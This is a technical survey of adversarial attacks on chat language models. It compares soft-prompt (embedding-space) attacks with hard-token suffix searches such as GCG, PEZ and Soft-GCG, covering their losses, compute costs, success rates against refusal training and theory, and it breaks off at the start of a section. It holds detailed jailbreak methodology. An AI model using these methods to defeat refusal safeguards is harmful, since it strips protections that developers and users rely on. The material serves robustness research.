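# Soft-prompt and hard-token adversarial attacks on language models: what each reveals and what each costs

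## How text enters a language model, and what an attacker can change

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers train chat models built on such networks to refuse certain requests and to answer the rest correctly. An adversarial attack is an input computed to defeat this training, so that the model complies with a request it would have refused or gives a wrong answer to a sum it would have gotten right.

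There are two main ways to compute an adversarial input. A hard-token attack searches for a sequence of tokens, the fixed units of text that a model reads and produces. A soft-prompt attack directly adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The two attacks differ at one step in how the model processes its input.

### From a prompt to a probability

A program called a tokeniser cuts a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It might cut "What is two plus two?" into six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary, so the prompt becomes a list of six whole numbers. A chat service also wraps the prompt in a chat template, extra tokens that mark where the user's words begin and end and where the assistant's turn starts (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering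 Vectors via Input Optimisation*). Developers often put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. The user controls only the text between the markers for the user's turn.

The model then looks up each token number in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token. Each row is that token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The rest of the network receives only these embeddings, so six tokens become a matrix with six rows.

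A stack of layers transforms these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions (in most chat models, only from earlier positions to later ones), and a second component processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The service uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the input and repeats the calculation.

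Nothing in this procedure separates instructions from data, so tokens from an untrusted source affect the output through the same mechanism as the developer's instructions. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of chat models to this single channel for instructions and data.

### The token or the vector

An attacker can intervene before the lookup or after it. Write $t_i$ for a list of $V$ entries, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, with a one at the place of the $i$-th token and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector). The lookup in the embedding matrix $E$ is then a multiplication:

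$$e_i = t_i E$$

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard-token attacks, which change $t_i$ but must keep it a one-hot vector, from embedding-space attacks, which can change $e_i$ to any vector. A soft prompt is a short sequence of these freely chosen vectors, each called a soft token.

Hard-token and soft-prompt attacks search very different spaces. The hard-token attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) can change 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to fill those 20 places, and there are no intermediate values between tokens. A soft prompt of the same length, in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, has 81,920 numbers that can each change by any small amount. The model's gradient (the rate at which the result changes as each number changes)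 gives a direction in which to adjust all of them at once.

Any hard prompt is also a soft prompt, with each soft token set to a row of $E$, but almost no soft prompt is a hard prompt. The best soft prompt of a given length, in a given position, therefore does at least as well as the best token sequence of that length. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, use this argument to treat free embeddings as an upper bound on what a search over tokens could achieve, and Akar uses a soft suffix for the same purpose. But an optimiser can stop well short of the best soft prompt, in which case its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

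The attacker also has to decide whether to add material before the user's request, as a prefix, or after it, as a suffix. Zou and colleagues append a suffix and leave the request unchanged. Schwinn and colleagues do the same with soft tokens, because changing the vectors of the request risked overfitting and worse text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) instead alters the vectors of existing tokens, so the visible prompt stays the same.

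Position matters because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point. A prefix can therefore change how it processes both the request and the answer, while a suffix can change only what comes after it. Li and Liang found a small effect of position on a harmless task, turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. With trained vectors in front of the table, their model scored 69.7 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human-written text. With the vectors between the table and the answer, where a suffix would sit, it scored between 66.7 and 67.9.

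### What the search minimises, and what counts as success

Both attacks need a number that falls as the attack improves. Usually the attacker fixes a target, a sequence of tokens $x^{\star}_{n+1}, \dots, x^{\star}_{n+H}$ that the model should produce after the input $x_{1:n}$, and minimises the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

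This is the target loss. The formula is the same for a soft prompt, except that vectors replace some of the input tokens. Suppose the target after "What is two plus two?" is "It is five", and the model assigns its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. The product is 0.004 and the loss is about 5.5. If an attack raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to about 0.18 and the wrong sum becomes the most likely reply.

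Attacks on refusals rarely use a full answer as the target. Zou and colleagues give two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, some of them more probable than the one the attacker writes down, and a full answer fits only one request. They instead target an affirmative opening that repeats the request, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. "Sure" alone would be too short a target, because an attack could make it probable by changing the subject, and the model would then answer a different question.

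The target loss is therefore a stand-in for the behaviour, so researchers separately report the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on which the attack produces the behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. This rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Zou and colleagues count an exact match as a success when the goal is a fixed string, and a reasonable attempt at the task, sometimes judged by a person, when the goal is compliance. Other tests search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this method can count nonsense as a success and miss a compliant answer that includes an apology. Akar found high success at suppressing refusals when the test was the absence of such phrases, but only partial success when a stricter classifier judged the same kind of output.

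The measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the rate was 68.5% when only the reply at the first step where the target opening appeared was scored, and 100% when a request counted as broken if any reply during the optimisation qualified. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless both of these choices match.

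A last choice concerns scope. A per-request attack optimises a fresh addition for every request. A universal attack looks for one addition $a$ that lowers the average loss over $N$ requests,

$$\min_{a} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(x^{(i)}, a\big),$$

where $a$ is a token string or a soft prompt. The fair test of a universal attack uses requests that played no part in the search. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. It succeeded on 88% of those 25 and on 84% of 100 new ones, so very little of its effect depended on the requests used to find it.

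### Where the two methods came from

Research on hard-token attacks began with classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) looked for the single-character change that would most harm the predictions of a model that sorts news stories by topic. Trying every change means running the model once for each, so they used the gradient with respect to the one-hot inputs, which estimates the effect of every possible swap from one forward and one backward pass. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the model's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

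The HotFlip paper also includes an early comparison of hard and soft perturbations. HotFlip's attacks succeeded 98% of the time on an ordinary classifier, 87% on one trained with an earlier method that added noise to embeddings without producing any text, and 69% on one trained on real character swaps. The comparison somewhat favours training on swaps, since the test attacks were also swaps.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the gradient method to short token sequences that work on any input. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search for a benign purpose, finding tokens that draw out what a model has already learned. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa judged the sentiment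 of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search for chat models, which they describe as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. GCG is now the standard hard-token attack.

Soft prompts began as a cheaper way to adapt a model to a task. Developers had normally fine-tuned the model, updating all its weights and storing a full copy for each task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the model and trained only a few vectors, called soft tokens, placed in front of the embedded input. A prompt of five soft tokens for Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model consists of 20,480 numbers. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes this method as removing the requirement that a prompt's vectors belong to real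 words. A later survey, *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), describes it as turning a discrete search for the best "hard" prompt into a continuous one.

Prompt tuning, the method of Lester and colleagues, is easily confused with prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang published the same year. Prompt tuning sets free vectors only at the input and lets the model compute everything above them, whereas prefix-tuning gives more control by setting the vectors at the added positions in every layer, overwriting what the model would have computed there. On the restaurant task, with a version of GPT-2 of about 345 million parameters, Li and Liang scored 69.7 with prefix-tuning. With free vectors at the input only, they scored 48.1 for one soft token, 62.2 for ten and 61.9 for twenty, so adding tokens did not close the gap. Using a larger model may close it, since Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning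 fell behind full fine-tuning on small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters, on a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

The names can also be confusing because "prefix" ordinarily means anything placed in front. A soft prompt placed before a request is a prefix in that sense, but the method is still prompt tuning as long as the attacker sets only the input vectors. This report uses "soft-prompt attacks" to mean attacks that set only these vectors.

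Prompt tuning needed few changes to become an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) kept the model frozen and still used gradient descent, but they replaced the correct answers to a task with the opening of a reply that agrees to a request the model should refuse. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move, and the resulting vectors did not correspond to words. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack triggered the target response for every request in the test set.

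### What access each attack needs

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and receive outputs. Soft-prompt and hard-token attacks differ more in the access needed to use them than in the access needed to find them.

GCG needs white-box access during the search because it relies on gradients. Some other hard-token searches need only black-box access, including one cited by Schwinn and colleagues that uses a genetic algorithm. GCG produces text, which anyone can paste into a chat window. Wallace and colleagues recognized early on the danger that one person with the weights could find a trigger and give it to any number of people without them. In a harmless example from Akar, adding a certain vector to a model's internal activations makes it answer in German, but someone has to make that change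 at every step of the reply. Simply typing a suffix found with a modified GCG had almost the same effect.

An attacker needs access to the model's input vectors both to optimise a soft prompt and to use it. Text entered in a text box passes through the tokeniser and the lookup table, which output only rows of the embedding matrix, so soft tokens can be entered only in the few systems that accept continuous inputs. An attacker also cannot simply reuse the vectors on another model because, as Schwinn and colleagues note, different models have different embedding spaces. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that score the reasoning steps of other models, adds a search over real tokens because free embeddings do not occur in deployed systems.

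Someone who holds the weights could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods and found that soft prompts needed less computation and removed refusals at least as often.

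## How each attack is computed

At each step of a soft-prompt or hard-token attack, the attacker runs the model forward on the current input to get the target loss, then runs a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vectors. A soft-prompt attack then moves the vectors a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. A hard-token attack has to replace whole tokens, so it uses the gradient to guess which replacements are worth trying.

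### The soft-prompt update

Let $e$ be the embedded request, $e_{adv}^{t}$ the soft prompt after $t$ steps, $F$ the model and $y$ the target. Schwinn and colleagues update the soft prompt with

$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(F(e \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}),\, y)\big)$$

where $\|$ joins the two sequences and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the soft prompt moves by exactly $\alpha$.

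Suppose three numbers in a soft token are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05, their gradients are 3.0, −0.001 and 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The signed update gives 0.19, −0.09 and 0.04. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size would give 0.17, −0.09999 and 0.046, so the second number would hardly move. Signed steps are useful when gradients differ greatly in size. They also keep each number within $T\alpha$ of its starting value after $T$ steps. But they don't shrink near a minimum, so the numbers can keep overshooting it unless the attacker reduces $\alpha$.

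Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, gradient descent with momentum (where each step carries over part of the previous one) and Adam. Signed descent was the most stable, so they used it throughout. Adam keeps running averages of each number's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. While a gradient stays steady, this ratio is close to plus or minus one, so Adam behaves much like signed descent. When the gradient keeps changing sign, the average gradient shrinks, and so does the step. Smaller steps should in principle help Adam settle, so the advantage of signed descent is an empirical result for these models and settings.

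The attack can move all the soft tokens at once because small changes nearly add up. If $g_i$ is the gradient for soft token $i$ and $\delta_i$ is its change, then

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

and the error in this estimate falls roughly fourfold when the steps are half as long. Replacing a token is a jump of fixed length, which the attacker can't halve. Two replacements that each lower the loss may raise it when made together, which is a good reason for a hard-token search to change one token at a time.

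Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of the vectors, since they wanted the model's worst-case behaviour. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, instead perturb the embeddings of the request and keep them within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their original values. Depending on how distance is measured, $\varepsilon$ limits either the size of the change in each number or the length of the whole change. Their simplest attack takes a single signed step of size $\varepsilon$. Another, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and brings the vectors back within the limit whenever they leave it.

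A cap on soft prompts can exclude real tokens. The best capped soft prompt can then do worse than the best token string, so it no longer gives an upper bound on hard-token attacks. Capping each soft token's norm at the largest norm of any real token embedding avoids this problem because every real token remains available.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five operations:

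1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current suffix to get, as HotFlip does, a gradient with respect to the one-hot choice of token at each position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Build a batch of $B$ candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one swap: a random position, filled with a random token from that position's shortlist.
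4. Run the model forward on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The prediction in the second operation is a straight-line estimate. Write $u_r$ for the embedding now at position $r$, $g_r$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, and $E_v$ for the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. As Ciosek and colleagues explain, the swap then changes the loss by roughly

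$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_r \cdot (E_v - u_r).$$

The right-hand side multiplies the change in embedding by the gradient at the old embedding. This estimate is accurate for very small changes, but the embeddings of real tokens may be far apart, and the gradient can change between them. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then chooses among them by exact loss.

Zou and colleagues used $k = 256$ and $B = 512$ with 20 changeable tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists keep 5,120 of these, and each step tests about a tenth of them. AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same batch size, this difference raised the rate of forcing an exact target string from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG.

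Ciosek and colleagues provide some evidence that the gradient doesn't have to be very accurate. They replaced it with a low-compute linear prediction from one of the model's intermediate layers, kept the exact evaluation of candidates, and ran both versions for 25 steps. Success on Llama-2-7B was 17.2% with the true gradient and 19.4% with the predicted one, a difference well within the margin of error. Random suffixes with no search succeeded 8.1% of the time. The experiment didn't include a version that draws candidates at random and then picks the one with the lowest exact loss, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gradient and how much from testing many candidates.

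In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues write it, the best candidate always replaces the current suffix, even if the candidate has a higher loss. When they searched for suffixes to use on other models, they kept the one with the lowest loss after 500 steps.

A universal attack needs only small changes to either method. For a soft prompt, the attacker takes the gradient of the average loss across all the requests. For GCG, Zou and colleagues limit each request's gradient to unit length so that none dominates, then add the gradients to make the shortlists. They pick the swap with the lowest total loss. They got better results by starting with one request and adding each new one only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

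### What a step costs

A soft-prompt step takes one forward and one backward pass. A GCG step takes the same two passes plus 512 forward passes, one to test each candidate. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as one or two forward passes, so a soft-prompt step equals about two or three forward passes in compute and a GCG step about 515. One GCG step therefore takes as much compute as roughly 170 to 260 soft-prompt steps. A full run of 500 GCG steps tests 256,000 candidates. A universal attack on 25 requests takes 12,800 forward passes per step to test each candidate on every request.

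These counts are a better measure of arithmetic than of running time. Zou and colleagues call the forward evaluations "by far the dominant computation", but the timings of Ciosek and colleagues fit poorly with this. Removing only the backward pass let them attack 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second, which implies it had taken a third to two thirds of the running time. One likely reason is that GPUs can evaluate many short candidates in parallel, so 512 forward passes take much less than 512 times as long as one.

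Schwinn and colleagues report that their attack on a single request needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative reply, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable hard-token attacks. Forward-pass counts give a similar ratio, since nine soft steps take about 18 to 27 passes and a full GCG run takes around 10,000 times more. But this ratio compares the soft attack's first success with GCG's full budget, and a GCG run that stopped at its first success would take fewer passes.

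### A two-dimensional example

A toy problem shows why a good soft prompt may not lead to a good token. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, R, P and Q, whose embeddings have only two numbers each, and a prompt that is one token long. Let the target loss be

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = (x - 0.4)^2 + 25\,(y - 0.4)^2.$$

An error in $y$ counts 25 times as much as an equal error in $x$. The best soft prompt is the point (0.4, 0.4), where the loss is zero. Both attacks start at R.

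| Token | Embedding | Loss | Distance from soft optimum | Cosine with soft optimum | Predicted change from R | Actual change from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | (0, 0) | 4.16 | 0.57 | undefined | – | – |
| P | (0.5, 0.8) | 4.01 | 0.41 | 0.97 | −16.4 | −0.15 |
| Q | (1.4, 0.4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | −9.1 | −3.16 |

The soft attack reaches zero loss in four steps of signed gradient descent. The gradient at R is (−0.8, −20), so a signed step with $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 0.1 to both $x$ and $y$, and the loss falls from 4.16 to 2.34, 1.04, 0.26 and then zero. With ordinary gradient descent, a step size above 0.04 makes $y$ overshoot by more each time. A step size of 0.02 gets $y$ right in one step but needs 57 steps to bring $x$ within 0.04 of its best value. The example favors signed descent because the optimum is equally far from R in $x$ and $y$.

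Now suppose the attacker has to send text. The token nearest to the soft optimum is P, by both straight-line distance and cosine (which compares only the directions of two vectors). But P has a loss of 4.01, so projecting to the nearest token loses nearly all the progress. The best token is Q, which is more than twice as far away. Distance weights errors in $x$ and $y$ equally, but the loss is more sensitive to $y$, so a large error in $x$ raises the loss less than a moderate one in $y$.

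GCG's straight-line prediction also ranks the tokens wrongly. At R the loss falls steeply as $y$ rises, and the prediction extends that slope all the way to P, where $y$ is 0.8. But the loss reaches its minimum halfway there and then rises again. The predicted change for P is −16.4, although the loss at R is only 4.16 and can't go below zero. If GCG shortlists both P and Q, it computes their exact losses and correctly moves to Q.

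A long shortlist protects the attack from errors in the gradient. With a shortlist of one, the search would fail because it would never test Q. It would test only P and move there. From P the gradient is (0.2, 20), which predicts a change of −16.1 for going back to R and −7.8 for going to Q, so the search would return to R and then keep alternating between R and P.

In the example, if a cap keeps each number within 0.2 of its value at R, the best soft prompt is (0.2, 0.2). Its loss is 1.04, slightly worse than Q's.

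Another constraint that might seem to help is to keep the soft prompt inside the convex hull of the tokens, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Here the hull is the triangle with corners R, P and Q, and the soft optimum is already inside it:

$$(0.4, 0.4) = \tfrac{10}{23}R + \tfrac{10}{23}P + \tfrac{3}{23}Q.$$

The constraint therefore changes nothing, and the nearest token is still P. Choosing the token with the largest weight doesn't help either, because R and P tie at about 43% each, and Q, the best token, has the smallest weight of the three. The numbers were chosen to make every shortcut fail, so the example can't show how often this happens in a real model with thousands of dimensions.

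### PEZ: real tokens with a continuous memory

Several methods are designed to match the speed of a soft-prompt attack and still finish with real tokens. The most direct one replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding after every gradient step. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that such a search can get stuck. If the step is short compared with the gaps between token embeddings, the replacement returns each vector to where it started. In the example, a step of size 0.01 from R leads to (0.008, 0.2). The nearest token is still R, so the search never leaves it.

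Their method, PEZ, borrows a solution from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. It keeps a continuous prompt $P$ in memory and repeats

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P'),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_E$ replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding and $\gamma$ is the step size. The model processes the real tokens $P'$, while the update goes to the continuous copy. Small steps can therefore accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest.

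When PEZ runs on the example with $\gamma = 0.01$, the continuous copy reaches (0.024, 0.6) after three steps, where P is the nearest token. The gradient at P pushes the copy back down, and the projected token then alternates between R and P while $x$ slowly increases. PEZ first reaches Q after about 250 steps. But the gradient at Q pushes the copy back towards smaller $x$, so it soon leaves, and from then on only about one step in eight lands on Q. The result therefore depends on which prompt the attacker keeps. The algorithm in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* returns the last one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which uses PEZ to find text that matches a picture, runs 3,000 steps and returns the prompt that best matches the picture.

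PEZ uses real tokens in every forward pass, so it loses strength during the search rather than suddenly at the end. It computes the gradient at one point and applies the update to another, and it never tests a range of alternatives as GCG does, so errors in the straight-line prediction go uncorrected. In tests by Zou and colleagues, PEZ succeeded on at most 11% of requests. However, the 16 copies of PEZ they ran for 500 steps used at most a tenth of the arithmetic in 500 steps of GCG. More computation might have narrowed the gap, but these results give no reason to expect that it would have closed it.

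### Mixtures of real embeddings

Another group of methods gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. If the weights for one position are $w_v$, then

$$e = \sum_v w_v E_v, \qquad w_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_v w_v = 1.$$

Some attacks represent each position in the prompt as a weighted average of token embeddings, without requiring that one weight be one and the rest zero. The resulting vector always lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings, and the attacker can use the gradient to adjust all the weights together. At the end, the attacker usually keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

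The simplest way to keep the weights valid is to optimise unrestricted scores and turn them into weights with the softmax function. This doesn't push the weights towards a single token, so the search may settle on a blend that no token matches. In the example, a blend of half R and half P, with no Q, gives the point (0.25, 0.4) and a loss of only 0.02. Using either R or P alone puts the loss back above 4.

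The search space is also larger than for a soft prompt. Twenty positions with a vocabulary of 32,000 need 640,000 weights, while a soft prompt of the same length has 81,920 numbers. Because the weights far outnumber the dimensions, many weightings produce the same vector. The token with the largest weight may therefore depend on which weighting the optimiser happened to reach, even if the vector itself works well.

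*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) adjusts the weights directly. After each gradient step, a projection finds the closest valid set of weights. It subtracts the same amount from each weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount that makes the total one. For example, subtracting 0.2 turns weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 into 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This projection can remove tokens from the mixture entirely, whereas softmax can only make their weights very small.

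A further projection reduces the error that comes from blending. It pushes the weights out to a chosen distance from the point where all tokens are equal, then repairs them again. The method gradually strengthens this push, uses Adam for its updates, and returns to the best solution so far if it goes too long without improving. The push favours whichever token already has the most weight. In the example, one push to a distance of 0.6 turns a blend of 55% R and 45% P into about 57% and 43%. Repeating the push without a gradient step would eventually produce R, the worst of the three tokens.

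*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version of projected gradient descent with one safeguard: after every step, it converts the weights into tokens, computes the loss of that string and remembers the best one. The final text therefore has the lowest loss of any string the search visited. The method also replaces the fixed target with a set of replies sampled from the model, so more than one way of complying can lower the loss.

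The remaining approach adds randomness. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced a method known as GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It uses the Gumbel-softmax formula

$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\phi$ holds the scores for one position, $g$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. With this kind of noise, the token with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the softmax probabilities. The formula gives a smooth version of that draw, so gradients can pass through it. This also allows the attacker to add smooth penalties, for instance on text that reads badly. GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them.

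The temperature controls how much the tokens are blended. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2, and 99.995% and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. If the temperature stays high, the search may end on a blend. At low temperatures each draw is nearly a single token, so an even mix of R and P would produce R half the time and P half the time, for an average loss of about 4.1, and the search would do better to concentrate on Q. However, weights this close to zero or one barely respond to small changes in the scores, so most draws give little gradient, and a search that starts at a low temperature learns slowly.

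Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), deals with this by lowering the temperature during the search. One schedule lowers it steadily from 2.0 to 0.1. Another lowers it from 2.5 to 1.0 over the first half of the run, to 0.5 over the next quarter, and to 0.01 over the last quarter. At the end, the method keeps the highest-scoring token at each position. Some runs also replace the target loss with one that pushes each target token to score above its closest rival by a set margin, so that the attack is more likely to still work after the change to real tokens.

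In Cakar and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a run of their attack took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. They say that loading the model took more of the 2.5 minutes than the search did. The attack's suffixes did at least as well as GCG's under a test that looks for refusal phrases. Cakar and colleagues take the success of the final suffixes as a sign that cooling overcomes the degradation from discretisation, but they don't report the loss immediately before and after the change to tokens, which would measure that degradation directly.

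When a fixed total of 500 steps was divided between Soft-GCG and GCG in different proportions, runs with more Soft-GCG steps did better. The researchers had expected to need GCG at the end to repair the damage done by discretisation. The comparison used only 25 requests for the search and 10 for testing, but it suggests that, at least on this model, a well-cooled mixture can reach a usable token string without the compute-intensive exact search.

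## Theory: how much control vectors give compared with tokens

For a given length and position, the best soft prompt does at least as well as the best token string. The weighted averages that Soft-GCG and similar methods search come in between, because each token embedding is itself a weighted average with all the weight on one token:

$$\inf_{\text{all vectors}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \inf_{\text{convex hull}} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \min_{\text{tokens}} \mathcal{L}$$

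Here "inf" means the lowest value that the loss can approach, since with an unlimited vector the loss may get ever closer to that value without reaching it. The inequality holds for any model. In the earlier example with tokens R, P and Q, the three values are 0, 0 and 1.00.

A failed soft-prompt attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the optimiser can miss the best soft prompt. If gradient descent stalls at a loss of 3, a vector with a loss near zero may exist, and so may a token string with a loss of 1. Starting the soft-prompt search from the best known token string and keeping the prompt with the lowest loss partly solves this problem. The result can't be worse than that token string, but it may still be far from the best soft prompt.

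A string of 40 tokens may reach a lower loss than a soft prompt with 20 vectors, because the longer string is not a special case of the shorter soft prompt. Experiments have also found that lowering the target loss doesn't always produce more of the behaviour.

### Four kinds of prefix on one small model

Nobody can try every token string in a real chat model, so the right-hand side of the inequality is unknown. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoided this problem by using a vocabulary of two tokens, heads and tails. They trained a Transformer with one attention layer and 128 numbers per embedding to predict coin flips, where each training sequence came from a coin with a random bias. They then looked for a six-position prefix that would make the model predict as well as possible on a coin that lands heads 20%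 of the time.

The experiment compared four sets of prefixes. The first was hard tokens, for which all 64 strings were tried. The other three were weighted averages of the two tokens, arbitrary linear combinations of them, and free vectors in the embedding space, all optimized by gradient descent. Only the free vectors brought the model to the best possible performance on the new coin.

A short prefix of hard tokens can produce only certain predictions, and later flips can change them substantially. An ideal predictor that starts with no knowledge of the coin's bias, and has seen $k$ heads in $n$ flips, gives the next head a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Six flips with one head give 25%, and six with none give 12.5%, so no string of six gives 20%. One more head after the 25% string raises the prediction to 33%. A prefix of 98 flips with 19 heads gives exactly 20%, and the next flip changes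 that by less than one percentage point.

Six soft tokens therefore do better than six hard tokens here, but a hundred hard tokens would do almost as well on an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that a long enough token string gets an ideal predictor arbitrarily close to optimal on a single task that the training distribution covered.

The gap between weighted averages and free vectors may be much smaller in a chat model. With two tokens, the weighted averages form a line segment in a 128-dimensional space. Genewein and colleagues point out that large models usually have far more tokens than dimensions. Weighted averages of 32,000 embeddings can generally vary in all dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space.

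### Counting what an input can dictate

Set inclusion gives the order of the three minima but not the distances between them. A counting argument gives a rough idea of size. If a model always picks its most probable next token, each input leads to exactly one output. An attacker who controls $a$ tokens has $V^a$ possible inputs and can therefore produce at most $V^a$ different outputs. There are $V^t$ strings of $t$ tokens, so the attacker can't force every one of them unless $a$ is at least $t$.

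A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $p$ bits, can take $2^{dp}$ values, so choosing one takes $dp$ bits. With $d = 512$ and $p = 16$, that is 8,192 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. By this count, one vector carries as much information as about 525 tokens.

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, turned the count into a law that experiments can test. (The paper prints the number of possible vectors as $2^{2048}$, but 16 times 512 is 8,192. The slip doesn't carry over into its later figures.) Fort assumes that an attacker has to control $\chi$ bits of input to fix one bit of output, and calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. Fixing one output token then takes $\chi \log_2 V$ bits of input, so one vector can fix

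$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

tokens, and $a$ vectors can fix

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

One vector in the example would fix all 525 tokens if $\chi$ were 1, but only 26 if $\chi$ were 20. The formula doesn't include the number of layers or parameters, so a larger model should be easier to control only to the extent that its embeddings are longer.

To measure $\kappa$, Fort used random tokens for both the context and the target, so the model had no reason to expect the target. The attack added an adjustable vector to each of the first $a$ context embeddings and optimized these vectors with Adam for 300 steps. Fort then recorded the fraction of target tokens that the model ranked first when given the correct earlier tokens, and defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which this fraction fell to one half. Fort's claim that an attacker can dictate a hundred tokens exactly is therefore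 based on a target of that length with about half its tokens right.

The measurements fit the straight-line relation well. On EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was 124 for one vector, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight. Fort also made a single vector work on several contexts at once, each with its own random target. The reachable length fell from 124 tokens for one context to 71 per context for two, 34 for four and 17 for eight, so the contexts seem to share a fixed total number of controllable tokens. On the smallest Pythia model, putting up to about 100 tokens between the attack and the target had no visible effect, and control declined slowly beyond that.

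The evidence that $\chi$ is a constant is weaker. Fort's abstract gives a range of about 16 to 25 across model sizes and families. In the results table, the values are 15.0 to 25.0 for the five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but 26.8 and 28.9 for two other models and 49.0 for Microsoft's Phi-1. One vector controls 43 tokens in Phi-1, 78 in Phi-1.5 and 128 in Pythia-1.4B, although all three models have 2,048 numbers per embedding. Embedding length explains much of the variation in tokens controlled within the Pythia family, but clearly not all of it elsewhere.

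### The same count for tokens

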